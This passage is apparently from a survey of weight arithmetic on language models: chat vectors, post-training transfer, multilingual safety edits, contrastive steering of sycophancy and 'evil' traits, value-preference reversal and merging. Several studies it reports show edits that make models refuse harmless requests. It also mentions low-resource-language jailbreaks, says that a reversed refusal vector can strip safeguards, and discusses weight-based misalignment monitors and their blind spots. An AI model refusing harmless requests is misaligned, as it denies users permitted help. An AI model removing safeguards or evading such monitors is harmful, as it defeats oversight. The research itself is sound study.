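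Halving the vector removed a disproportionate share of its effect on safety, although the effects of weight changes are roughly proportional for small steps. One likely reason is that the model's text can change abruptly when its token scores change gradually. The Llama models in these experiments always chose the highest-scoring token. Suppose the token that begins a refusal scores 2 points below the token that begins a harmful answer, and the full vector raises it by 3. The refusal token then scores 1 point higher, and the model refuses. Half the vector raises it by only 1.5, which leaves it half a point lower, so the model complies. The same mechanism could switch the language of an answer at its first token.

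Safety and language may also share internal features. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports an experiment that changed a Qwen model's activations (the values passed between its layers) but not its weights. Steering with features that overlapped with language features cut unsafe answers by 4.00 percentage points, but the model lost its language completely. Features chosen to overlap less largely preserved the language but cut unsafe answers by only 2.43 points, from 19.64%. If a chat vector mixes safety and language in a similar way, scaling it by a single coefficient cannot keep the refusals and remove the English. This would also fit the results for Chinese-LLaMA, though nobody has traced the features in that model.

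### Post-training for a newer base model

Developers can use the same addition to avoid repeating post-training each time they update a base model. In *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights of Meta's Llama 3 base model from those of Llama 3 Instruct, the post-trained version, and added the difference to the newer Llama 3.1 base model. At 70 billion parameters, the resulting model reached about 95% of the average score of Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta had post-trained in the ordinary way.

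Over the 12 benchmarks, the transferred model averages 75.9, compared with 80.1 for Llama 3.1 Instruct and 76.2 for the old Llama 3 Instruct. Keeping the old assistant and transferring nothing would therefore also have given 95% of the new one's score. At 8 billion parameters, the transferred model averages 59.9, about 90% of the new assistant's 66.3, while the old assistant averages 58.9. The addition preserved the old post-training almost intact, but the newer base model brought little or no benefit on these tests.

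The largest shortfalls were in competition mathematics and tool use. On the MATH benchmark, the transferred 70-billion-parameter model scored 49.8 and the official one 66.2. On API-Bank, a test of calling software tools, the transferred model scored 82.9 and the official one 90.0. The API-Bank gap was much wider at 8 billion parameters, where the scores were 51.9 and 82.1. Cao, Wu and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.1's post-training was more thorough.

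In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) swapped post-training between the old and new 8-billion-parameter models by adding the weight difference from each model's post-training to the other's base model. On MATH, the new base model with the old post-training scored 29.9, while the old base model with the new post-training scored 44.7. The official assistants scored 28.8 (old) and 50.3 (new). Most of the improvement in mathematics therefore came with the weight difference. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as length limits, the new base model with the old post-training scored 83.3, higher than the new official assistant's 80.5.

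Cao, Wu and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores add like weights. They predicted each transferred model's score by taking the gain that post-training gave the old base model and adding it to the new base model's score. They report that this explained over 99% of the variation. A figure this high is easier to reach when some benchmarks are much harder than others, and the formula can miss badly on a single test. For API-Bank at 70 billion parameters, it predicts 13.3 + (85.2 − 37.9) = 60.6, but the transferred model scored 82.9. The new base model had scored lower on this test than the old one (13.3 against 37.9), and that loss evidently did not carry over to the transferred model.

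The case for the method is stronger when the new base model has been trained on information that the old assistant has not. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 further on a document it had not seen, then added the weight difference from post-training. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model correctly answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the document, while the ordinary assistant answered none correctly. The new model followed instructions as well as the ordinary assistant, but it scored lower on a function-calling test (56.5, down from 67.9) and a coding test (60.4, down from 69.5).

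All 12 benchmarks in the main comparison measure capability: knowledge, reasoning, code, mathematics, instruction following and tool use. None tests harmlessness, and neither do the six that Lin and colleagues used for Llama. So neither the 95% figure nor the finding that scores changed little as the scaling coefficient varied between 0.5 and 1.5 is evidence that refusals survived. In Chinese-LLaMA, a coefficient of 0.5 was enough to bring back unsafe answers, though that was a different and older model.

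### How far apart the versions can be

Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are evidently close enough for the transfer to work. To find out when it fails, Lin and colleagues took five snapshots from the pretraining of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Three came from the first stage, which used general web text, and two from a later stage with more science and mathematics. The researchers fine-tuned each snapshot on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added each resulting weight difference to the other snapshots.

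The last snapshot scored 65.5% on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, before any fine-tuning. Adding the weight difference from fine-tuning its nearest neighbour raised the score to 77.1%, slightly above the 75.5% it reached when fine-tuned directly. Adding the difference from the earliest snapshot cut the score to 19.6%. Both differences came from the same training data, so the mismatch between the models caused the failure. The researchers conclude that transfer works best when the model versions lie in a linearly connected region of low loss.

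Although the snapshots from the first stage were close to one another, transfer between them raised their scores without coming near the result of direct fine-tuning. The third snapshot scored 24.4% by itself, 39.8% with the weight difference from fine-tuning the second added, and 60.4% after its own fine-tuning. The researchers infer that a base model must already be fairly capable to benefit from transferred training.

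A transfer that works poorly can still be a useful starting point for fine-tuning. After the earliest snapshot's difference was added to the last snapshot, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 19.6% to 78.6%, higher than fine-tuning alone. A developer who can do some training may therefore get better results by adding the difference first, but these results are for mathematics and don't show how the extra training would affect refusals.

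### Safety tests that leave out refusals

Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) ran safety tests after a chat-vector transfer in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*. They adapted Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to seven languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Tamil, by adding new tokens to the vocabulary and training on ordinary text. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the Llama models with the vector scored 11 points below the original assistant. But the vector models scored better than the original assistants on ToxiGen and ImplicitHate, which test whether a model finds benign sentences more likely than hateful ones.

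The vector may not have caused the second result. Assistants that the researchers trained directly on the new language, without the vector, also beat the originals on both hate-speech tests, so better command of the language could explain much of the improvement. Neither kind of test includes requests for help with something harmful, so a model could score well on both and still comply with such requests.

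The same experiments also tested ElChat, which trains the chat model itself on the new language, merges it with the original, and copies back the weights of the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. With Llama 3.1, ElChat averaged 47% on IFEval in English, compared with 38% for the chat vector. On GSM8K, ElChat scored 58% and the chat vector 33%. Without the copied token weights, ElChat's GSM8K score fell to 37%, which suggests that a small formatting mismatch can cause a transfer to lose a good deal of ability. ElChat also works when no base model is public, whereas the chat vector requires both the base and chat weights. Microsoft, for example, withheld the base models of Phi-3 and Phi-4 for safety reasons.

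### Carrying refusals into languages with little safety data

Refusals learned in English often fail in other languages. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that refusals do not transfer reliably. In one early case, translating harmful prompts into languages with little training data got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for widely used languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) looked for the cause inside models, using prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In most combinations of model and language, harmful prompts produced less than 10% of the internal refusal signal that they produced in English.

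Weight arithmetic can add the missing refusals without safety data in each language. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 2,000 English safety examples and other copies on 70,000 to 80,000 instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. They then combined the safety model with each language model, based on how much each layer had changed in training as a share of its model's total change. Layers with a larger share in the safety model come from that model, layers with a larger share in the language model come from the language model, and the rest are averages of the two.

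On MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in many languages, the original model gave unsafe answers 46.0% of the time on average, as judged by Google's Gemma 3 27B. The language-trained copies did so 53.9% of the time, so ordinary instruction data had made the models less safe. Training on the language and safety data together gave 38.7%, plain task arithmetic 34.9% and layer-wise swapping 31.4%. The copy trained only on English safety examples had the lowest rate, 24.2%, but it had no extra training in the target languages. The difference between mixed training and swapping was much larger in Korean, where the rates were 37.1% and 12.8%.

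The method failed for Swahili in a second model, Qwen3 8B. The original model gave unsafe answers to 72.9% of the prompts, the swapped model to 74.3%, and the English safety model to 75.8%. The English safety model's training had not made its Swahili answers safer, so its layers had no improvement to transfer.

Another approach computes a small weight change from the model's activations, with no second model to subtract. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, first looked for "safety neurons", hidden units whose activity differs strongly between harmful and harmless prompts. For harmful prompts in a target language, they then sought a change ΔW in these units' incoming weights that would make the units respond as they do in English. The change minimises

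‖X_h ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_s ΔW‖² + μ‖ΔW‖²

X_h holds the layer's inputs for harmful prompts in the target language and X_s its inputs for harmless prompts. D is the gap between the desired English activity and the current response. The first term closes that gap, the second penalises any change on the harmless prompts, and the third keeps the edit small. The positive numbers γ and μ set the balance. This is a least-squares problem, so the solution takes one calculation:

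ΔW = (X_hᵀX_h + γX_sᵀX_s + μI)⁻¹ X_hᵀD

where I is the identity matrix. A further step keeps only the strongest few directions of the change. The calculation treats the units as linear, so the edited model matches the English activity only approximately.

Liang and colleagues tested seven Llama and Qwen models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 313 harmful prompts in each language. They compared the edit with MPO, a preference-training method meant to make a model prefer safe answers in other languages as strongly as it does in English. In Bengali, Qwen2.5-7B gave 98 unsafe answers at first, 60 after the edit, 25 after MPO and 11 after both. On average across languages, MPO left fewer unsafe answers than the edit in the five Qwen models but more in the two Llama models, and combining them left the fewest in all seven. In Hebrew, however, the edit increased unsafe answers from 109 to 115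 in the smaller Llama model and from 39 to 46 in the larger.

The researchers measured usefulness by mathematics and general knowledge, where most scores barely changed, and did not test for over-refusal. An edit that pushes activity towards a pattern associated with harmful requests could plausibly make a model refuse innocent ones. The penalty on X_s is meant to prevent this, but it covers only the harmless prompts included in the calculation, and the choice of prompts matters. When the researchers used only one of their two sets of anchor prompts, a Llama model's multilingual mathematics score fell from 18.36% to 0.11% and its unsafe rate rose to 68.57%.

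A related edit gives some idea of how many harmless requests a model might refuse. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, strengthened refusals by changing a model's weights along the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In Yi-6B-Chat, refusals of harmful requests rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, while compliance with ordinary requests fell from 99.6% to 97.7%. Compliance fell further in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 98.6% to 91.4%. The ordinary requests were everyday instructions, so the drop would probably be larger on harmless requests that look risky.

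Developers can also generate the missing training data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) used templates to build safety data in 43 languages. SFT on these data cut the attack success rate of Llama 3.1's instruct model on MultiJail from 3.3% to 1.2%, averaged over nine languages other than English, and DPO brought it to 0.9%. These rates can't be compared with the much higher ones reported for layer swapping, because the tests gave very different results even before any change. Shin and Hwang's judge put the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at 46.0%. The two judges in their study also disagreed widely. Gemma rated 72.9% of the original Qwen3's Swahili answers unsafe, while Qwen3Guard, a model built to flag unsafe text, rated 27.2% unsafe. Determining whether arithmetic or training did better requires testing both with the same judge and prompts.

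Models without a common ancestor need another method. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses distillation, in which a student model writes answers and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each token. The teacher, a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on safety-oriented text from pretraining onward, improved the safety of Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, which belong to a different family. The students did not inherit the teacher's weak general capabilities. One student of the teacher's size averaged 48.20% on capability tests, compared with 27.42% for the teacher. Later fine-tuning on mathematics raised the success rate of attacks on that student by 5.00 percentage points, compared with 11.58 for the same model with ordinary safety training. Distillation still requires training each student, but it can pass on the teacher's safety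 behaviour without the rest of its post-training, whereas a chat vector transfers everything that post-training changed.

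## Isolating one value as a direction in the weights

Making a model less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter users and agree with their mistakes) without changing its language, knowledge or answer format requires a narrower weight difference than a chat vector. Whether such a difference exists depends partly on how training stores a trait and partly on how well the training data separate that trait from everything else.

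### Subtracting a vector trained on toxic text

In an early attempt, Ilharco and colleagues used subtraction to cut GPT-2 Large's toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. They generated 1,000 texts from each model, beginning each with "I don't care if this is controversial" to provoke toxic output. They tried coefficients from 0 to 1 and kept the largest that raised perplexity by no more than 0.5. The loss of fluency was therefore small partly because they chose the coefficient to limit it.

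Subtraction worked less well in smaller models. The toxic share fell from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small, where the difference is 12 texts and could be chance. Another method reversed the usual training to make GPT-2 Large less likely to produce toxic comments. This removed all toxic output but raised perplexity above 10 billion, so the model no longer produced usable text. Reversed training can increase the loss without limit, whereas a task vector has a fixed length and the experimenter chooses how much of it to subtract.

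In their image experiments, Ilharco and colleagues found that subtraction removed more of a skill when fine-tuning had added more of it. If a model already shows a behaviour strongly, fine-tuning on that behaviour changes little, and the resulting vector gives no clear direction to move away from. This limits the method's use for alignment, because the traits a model shows most strongly are often the ones people most want to remove.

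The vector also contains more than toxicity. The training texts were reader comments from the web, so fine-tuning on them teaches their style and subjects as well as their insults, and subtraction reverses all of it. This did little visible harm to GPT-2, but the researchers tested only toxicity and perplexity. Subtraction could do more harm to an assistant, because removing a vector trained on sycophantic answers could also reverse what the same training taught about answering questions.

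### The contrastive difference

Subtracting one fine-tuned model from another can remove what their training had in common. Start with a model with weights θ₀. Train one copy to show a trait and another to show its opposite, using the same questions and answer format. Suppose that both copies learn a shared component s, such as the format, and that the trait moves them by equal amounts in opposite directions, +v and −v. Then

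θ₊ = θ₀ + s + v

θ₋ = θ₀ + s − v

θ₊ − θ₋ = 2v

Subtracting one fine-tuned model's weights from the other's cancels the starting weights and the shared component s, leaving twice v. Averaging the two task vectors leaves s. For example, if the task vectors are (0.3, 0.5) and (0.3, −0.1), their difference is (0, 0.6), so v is (0, 0.3), and their average is (0.3, 0.2), which is s. Subtracting only the first task vector would reverse the trait but also undo s.

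This arithmetic works for any two vectors, whatever they contain, because it is always possible to call half their difference v and their average s. The real assumption is that v holds only the trait and s holds everything else. If the two copies learn different amounts, the result is

θ₊ − θ₋ = (v₊ + v₋) + (s₊ − s₋)

The last bracket contains everything besides the trait that differs between the training runs, including chance differences. For example, if the sycophantic answers in the data are longer than the others, adding the weight difference to a model also makes its answers longer.

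The trait part can also be wrong. The examples meant to show the opposite of sycophancy may show bluntness, or contradict users who are right. The two sets of examples may also contribute unequally. A model that already never gives evil answers learns mostly s from examples of good behaviour, so the difference is closer to v than to 2v and comes almost entirely from the evil examples.

A single name may also cover several traits. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) cites work that separated sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise, and sycophancy about facts from sycophancy about opinions. The paper found no usable direction for giving in to pushback in the two models. These results concern activations, but a contrastive difference trained on a mixture of such behaviours would mix them in the weights too.

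Finally, cancelling s in the weights does not guarantee a clean effect on the outputs, since the effects of weight changes add only approximately.

### Contrastive weight steering

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (Fierro and Roger, 2026) describes contrastive weight steering, a method for changing an assistant's character. Fierro and Roger asked a model simple questions under a system prompt that requested a trait, and again under one that requested its opposite. They then trained an adapter on each set of answers, without the system prompts. The difference between the two trained models' weights, multiplied by a coefficient, can be added to the original model or to another model fine-tuned from it. Researchers also use this kind of subtraction to make preference vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness.

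Fierro and Roger deliberately used narrow data to imitate a future in which people can reliably judge a model only in situations much simpler than those where it is used. They therefore tested whether the effect carried over to unfamiliar settings. They also compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning on the desired answers and with activation steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it runs. They calculated this vector from the average difference between activations on the two sets of answers.

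Activation steering was surprisingly weak on sycophancy tests that differed from the training questions. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of answers as well as their tone. Another test used a model fine-tuned on arithmetic problems in which the user suggested an answer. The suggestion was always right in training and always wrong in the test, so a model that had learned to agree would fail. Weight steering again reduced sycophancy more effectively than activation steering.

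Models steered towards "evil" answers also took a multiple-choice test on ethical and unethical actions. When the models answered directly, activation steering carried over to the test less well than weight steering did. When they reasoned in writing first, the results depended heavily on the format, and activation steering more often produced a final answer that contradicted the reasoning.

In one comparison, fine-tuning on mathematics weakened a model's refusals. Weight steering restored refusals of harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems, while activation steering based on the same refusal data did not. Mixing refusal examples into the mathematics training also worked on these unfamiliar requests, better than the researchers had expected. A developer who controls the training run may therefore have little need for weight arithmetic.

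Fierro and Roger report that weight steering achieved stronger control than activation steering before general capabilities declined. They caution that they used fairly simple tasks, tested only one kind of activation steering in their main comparison, and checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests.

There is a mathematical reason why the two kinds of steering differ. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, treat activation steering as an approximation of a weight change. Let h(x, k) be a layer's activations for input x after adding k times a weight difference. For small k,

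h(x, k) ≈ h(x, 0) + k · ∂h(x, 0)/∂k

Activation steering would need to add the derivative, which varies with the input. A single steering vector can at best equal the derivative's average over many inputs, so the approximation gets worse when the derivative varies a lot between inputs. It also gets worse when k is large enough for curvature to matter. A weight edit has neither restriction, so it can change different answers in different ways, which may be why it changed content as well as tone.

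*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) describes another difference between fine-tuning and steering. Each block of a network computes a term and adds it to the block's input. Fine-tuning the block changes only the added term, while steering after the block changes the sum.

### What else the edit changes

In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) tested contrastive weight steering on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They subtracted three traits from the weights while using a system prompt that told the model to show them, and GPT-4.1 mini scored each trait from 0 to 100. The "plain vector" in the table is an ordinary task vector, trained only on answers that show the trait. The last two columns give accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, where the unedited Llama scored 77.1% and the unedited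 Qwen 78.5%.

| Model and trait | Unedited | Activation steering | Plain vector | Contrastive | GSM8K, plain vector | GSM8K, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.4 | 58.7 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 75.9 | 77.2 |
| Llama, hallucination | 97.5 | 79.1 | 26.0 | 3.3 | 75.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.1 | 53.7 | 32.3 | 24.9 | 76.7 | 77.6 |
| Qwen, evil | 69.9 | 12.8 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 79.7 | 15.7 |
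| Qwen, hallucination | 79.9 | 38.6 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 76.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.7 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 5.8 | 79.8 | 80.4 |

The contrastive difference suppressed the trait more than the plain vector in all six cases, but in two of them it nearly destroyed the model's ability to solve mathematics problems. The hallucination edit cut Llama's GSM8K accuracy to 0.3%, yet its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell only from 68.3% to 64.2%. The edited model may have kept its knowledge but stopped writing out solutions, perhaps because an edit against making things up also discouraged answering. Narrow multiple-choice tests, like those in the original study, can miss this kind of failure.

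The choice of coefficient probably contributed to the loss of mathematical ability. Perin and colleagues tuned it while adding each trait, keeping the value that gave the highest trait score with coherent answers. To remove the trait, they reversed the sign without further tuning. The coefficients ranged from 4 to 18, so the edits were many times larger than the weight differences that training had produced. Smaller coefficients might have preserved more mathematical ability but removed less of the trait.

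Subtracting two traits at once can also weaken the effect on one of them. The edit against sycophancy lowered Qwen's sycophancy score to 5.8, but adding the edit against evil raised it to 30.1.

Perin and colleagues also edited models without fine-tuning, by converting activation steering vectors into weight changes, and measured how each edit affected the other traits. The edits against hallucination did not isolate that trait. In Qwen, the hallucination edit cut the evil score from 69.9 to 0.02, slightly lower than the 0.17 left by the edit against evil, and cut sycophancy from 64.7 to 6.6. In Llama, the hallucination edit cut evil from 95.4 to 26.2, although the edit against evil left hallucination almost unchanged at 93.8. The hallucination edits may have made the models less likely to follow the system prompts that requested these traits, which would lower all three scores.

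Refusals have a similar problem. In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) made contrastive differences for five categories of harm in six models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For each category, they trained one copy of a model to begin its answers to harmful requests with a refusal and another to begin with agreement. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the difference for crime raised refusals of harmful requests from 42.2% to 86.0%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1.2% to 15.4%. This is unsurprising, because the difference represents refusing as opposed to complying, and both copies were trained only on harmful requests, with no examples of when to comply.

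The researchers reduced the side effect by editing less of the model. They ranked components by how much they influenced whether an answer began like a refusal, then trained only the highest-ranked ones, which contain less than 5% of the weights. With the restricted crime edit, the model refused 83.6% of harmful requests and 2.6% of harmless ones. But restricting the sexual content edit left refusals of harmful requests about the same (63.8%, compared with 63.6% unrestricted) and increased refusals of harmless ones from 3.8% to 7.2%. Refusal did not depend only on the selected components. In Gemma 3 4B, editing the lowest-ranked components raised refusals of hateful requests from 64.6% to 87.0%, compared with 91.0% for the highest-ranked ones.

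Even the restricted edits did not separate the categories. On SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, the crime edit raised Llama's refusals of health requests from 50% to 90%, while the health edit raised them to 80%. The test has only ten prompts per category on average, so the difference between the two edits means little, but similar increases appeared across most categories. This spillover is useful for broadening refusals but a drawback for changing the policy on one subject. The same arithmetic with the sign reversed can also remove safeguards.

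Ordinary training, too, shifts values other than the one it targets. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on one value at a time, taken from the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, and measured how 66 values shifted. The similarity between two values' written descriptions hardly predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The researchers also tried contrastive weight directions as predictors, but the best methods used activations and reached 0.45, so much of the spillover remains hard to predict before training.

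### Watching for a trait during training

A trait direction can also help detect harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Fierro and Roger measured the cosine similarity between the weight changes from such training and an "evil" direction. With a few exceptions, this measure distinguished the harmful training runs from control runs. The method doesn't require a prompt that makes the model misbehave, so it might reveal a rare behaviour that ordinary tests never trigger.

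The researchers call this evidence preliminary and doubt that a single, possibly unreliable number would be enough to act on. A direction built from obviously evil answers may detect only the kind of misalignment that people can recognise. It would also miss bad behaviour that arises from a model's reasoning during use rather than from a change in its weights.

Other measures of weight changes have been less successful. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared weight changes with the direction that would most rapidly increase a measure of misalignment in the original model. The weight changes in three broadly misaligned models had cosines of only 0.003 to 0.004 with this direction, lower than that of the first step of training on harmless chat. This is compatible with Fierro and Roger's result, because they used the difference between two trained models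 rather than a gradient at the starting point, but it does mean that the choice of reference direction matters a great deal.

A trait can also disappear while its direction stays in the weights. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers built steering edits into models' weights and then fine-tuned the models. Even when the behaviour largely reverted, the fine-tuning had undone 0.4% of the edit on average and never more than 2%. A monitor that looked only for the edit would still have reported the trait as present.

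### Reversing a choice between two values

Evil and sycophancy are faults that most people would want to reduce. In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) asked whether a direction in the weights can encode a preference between two good things. They used GPT-4o to write 12,000 two-option dilemmas that set honesty against justice, justice against autonomy, or autonomy against honesty. In one, a teenager learns that a younger sibling has been lying about homework and must either tell their parents or keep the secret.

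Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters were fine-tuned to choose the option that favoured one value, without naming the value in the prompt. Before fine-tuning, the models mostly picked whichever option came first. After SFT, they chose the intended option in more than 98% of new dilemmas from the same source and more than 90% of 60 dilemmas written by people. DPO gave similar results.

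The researchers then tried to reverse a model's preference for honesty over justice. Subtracting the model's whole task vector from the base model produced unusable output. Fine-tuning had taught the model to answer in the required format as well as which option to choose, and the subtraction reversed both.

The solution separates the two parts. It requires the base model θ₀, the model θ₁ that is to be reversed, and two other models trained on opposite sides of another conflict, such as justice over autonomy and autonomy over justice. These last two models have task vectors Δ₂ and Δ₂′.

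1. Calculate the task vector of the model to be reversed: Δ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀.
2. Average the two opposed task vectors: Δ_instr = ½(Δ₂ + Δ₂′). If their preferences cancel, what remains is the shared skill of answering such questions. This is the component s in the earlier derivation.
3. Find how much of Δ₁ lies along this direction, α = (Δ₁ · Δ_instr) / ‖Δ_instr‖², and remove it: Δ_pref = Δ₁ − αΔ_instr.
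4. Add the answering skill to the base model and subtract the preference: θ_new = θ₀ + γ₁Δ_instr − γ₂Δ_pref.

If a model has two weights and the opposed task vectors are (0.4, 0.3) and (0.4, −0.3), their average is (0.4, 0). If Δ₁ is (0.3, 0.2), then α is 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75, and the preference part is (0.3, 0.2) − (0.3, 0) = (0, 0.2). With γ₁ and γ₂ both 0.5, step 4 changes the base weights by (0.2, −0.1). Subtracting all of Δ₁ would change them by (−0.3, −0.2), moving the first weight in the wrong direction.

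Step 3 makes the two parts orthogonal whether or not they were separate in the trained model. If some of the preference lay along Δ_instr, the method would treat it as answering skill and fail to reverse it. Agarwal and Choudhury chose γ₁ and γ₂ by trying many combinations on dilemmas labelled with the reversed preference. Values between about 0.3 and 0.8 worked best.

The reversed 1-billion-parameter model kept at least 93% of the accuracy of direct training on justice against autonomy, and at least 80% on the other two pairs. The larger model usually kept 96% or more, and its lowest result was about 85%, for one pair in Hindi. These percentages overstate how well the method works, because guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy. If direct training reaches 98% accuracy, 80% of that is about 78%, which is about three fifths of the way from guessing to direct training.

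The method saves little work in this setting. It requires three fine-tuned models, plus labelled dilemmas for choosing the coefficients. Anyone with training data that favours honesty over justice could instead swap the correct answers and train one model directly on the reverse preference. The experiment is more interesting as evidence that the preference and the answering skill are separable enough that one can change without destroying the other.

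### Why two preferences did not make a third

If a model ranks honesty above justice and justice above autonomy, it should also rank honesty above autonomy to be consistent. Agarwal and Choudhury tried to produce this third preference by combining the vectors for the first two. The resulting models chose almost at random, even after an extensive search for the best coefficients.

The two preference vectors that Agarwal and Choudhury measured were nearly orthogonal, so they evidently did not share a justice component in the way the simplest account of values in the weights would require. In that account, honesty, justice and autonomy each have their own direction, h, j and a. The first preference is h − j and the second is j − a, so adding them should have worked, giving h − a, the preference for honesty over autonomy. If the three directions were orthogonal and equally long, the two preference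 vectors would have a cosine of −0.5 rather than about 0, because both contain j with opposite signs.

Orthogonality alone does not explain the failure, since orthogonal weight changes can still interact or have similar effects. A useful comparison would be the angle between vectors from two separate training runs on the same preference. If those vectors were also nearly orthogonal, the angles would be weak evidence about values. Adding separately trained preferences failed, but a model trained on the first two conflicts together might still extend its ranking to the third.

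### What a forced choice can show

Testing values through conflict makes sense because almost any assistant will endorse honesty when it requires no sacrifice, and only a choice that sacrifices something else reveals a priority. Liu and colleagues define values this way too, following the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who held that values are most apparent when something challenges them. Agarwal and Choudhury also randomised the order of the options, so a habit of picking the first one cannot explain the high accuracy of their trained models.

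But a model can score well by learning to recognise which option the dataset associates with honesty, perhaps from cues such as whether the option involves telling someone or keeping a secret. The human-written dilemmas make this less likely, but there are only 20 for each pair of values, so one answer changes a score by five percentage points. The labels are also open to dispute. In the homework example, the teenager wants to be fair to the sibling, yet the researchers label keeping the secret as respect for autonomy. An automated check proposed changes to 4,055 of the 12,000 dilemmas, including corrected labels and clearer wording.

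The models answered only A or B, so they gave no reasons and could not propose a third option, such as urging the sibling to confess. The choices are also about what somebody else should do, so they would not reveal whether a model that advises the teenager to tell the truth might still mislead its own users. Fierro and Roger's steered models behaved differently when they answered directly than when they reasoned first, which is another reason not to assume that a preference for A or B carries over to conversation.

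Finally, each preference is absolute in the training data. The option that favours honesty is always labelled correct, even when the truth matters little and the other value is badly compromised. People who care more about honesty than autonomy still make exceptions, and an assistant would have to as well. A model therefore scores highly on this test by applying the preference more rigidly than it should in ordinary use.

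## Merging compared with joint preference training

An assistant usually has to be both helpful and harmless. Developers can combine these goals during training, by putting both preferences into one objective or dataset, or afterward, by merging the weights of separately trained helpful and harmless models. Both methods use preference training, so comparing them shows when best to combine the goals, not whether weight arithmetic could replace RLHF or DPO altogether. The models in these comparisons have 3 to 8 billion parameters.

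### Averaging models trained on different rewards

Suppose a developer has two reward models, R₁ and R₂, that score different qualities of an answer. The usual joint method, multi-objective reinforcement learning, trains one model on a weighted sum:

(1 − μ)R₁ + μR₂

The developer chooses μ, a number between 0 and 1, before training, and has to train again to try another value.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed averaging the weights instead of the rewards:

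1. Train one copy of the same SFT model on each reward, which gives weights θ₁ and θ₂.
2. Average them: θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, with λ between 0 and 1.
3. Try several values of λ on held-out prompts and keep the one that best matches what the user wants.

Two training runs can give a range of models, because their weights can be merged in different proportions. An equal average is a cautious way to merge them because it lies on the straight line between the two trained models, where the loss often stays low.

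The method rests on two hypotheses. The first is that averaging the weights does at least as well as averaging the scores:

R_k(θ(λ)) ≥ (1 − λ)R_k(θ₁) + λR_k(θ₂), for each reward R_k

Under the first hypothesis, for example, if the two models score 8 and 2 on completeness, their equal average should score at least 5. The second, more demanding hypothesis is that the averaged models are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other model scores higher on one reward without scoring lower on the other. Nobody can check this against every possible model, so Rame and colleagues compared the averaged models with models trained jointly using the same procedure.

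The researchers trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, to summarize text with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. The averaged models scored above the straight line between the two specialists, as the first hypothesis requires. To compare the whole range of trade-offs, they measured the area between each method's results and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. On news articles the area was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for joint training. On Reddit posts it was 1.176 for averaging and 1.186 for joint training. In other fields, averaging did better at generating images, while joint training did slightly better at teaching a simulated body to walk.

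None of the language experiments used a harmlessness reward. In the assistant experiment, all the reward models judged whether answers were adequate and differed only in how their developers had built them. Models trained on such similar goals are probably easier to average than one trained to answer and one trained to refuse.

### Adding a helpfulness vector and a harmlessness vector

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, tested merging on the two goals themselves. Their dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, records both which of two answers is more helpful and which is less harmful. They trained four copies of an SFT model with DPO. Two learned to prefer the helpful answers and the harmless answers. The other two learned the opposite preferences, from the same data with the better and worse answers swapped. Subtracting opposed models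 gives two preference vectors, which Liang and colleagues added to the SFT model:

θ_new = θ_SFT + η₁(θ_helpful − θ_unhelpful) + η₂(θ_harmless − θ_harmful)

In the main tests, both scaling coefficients, η₁ and η₂, were 1.

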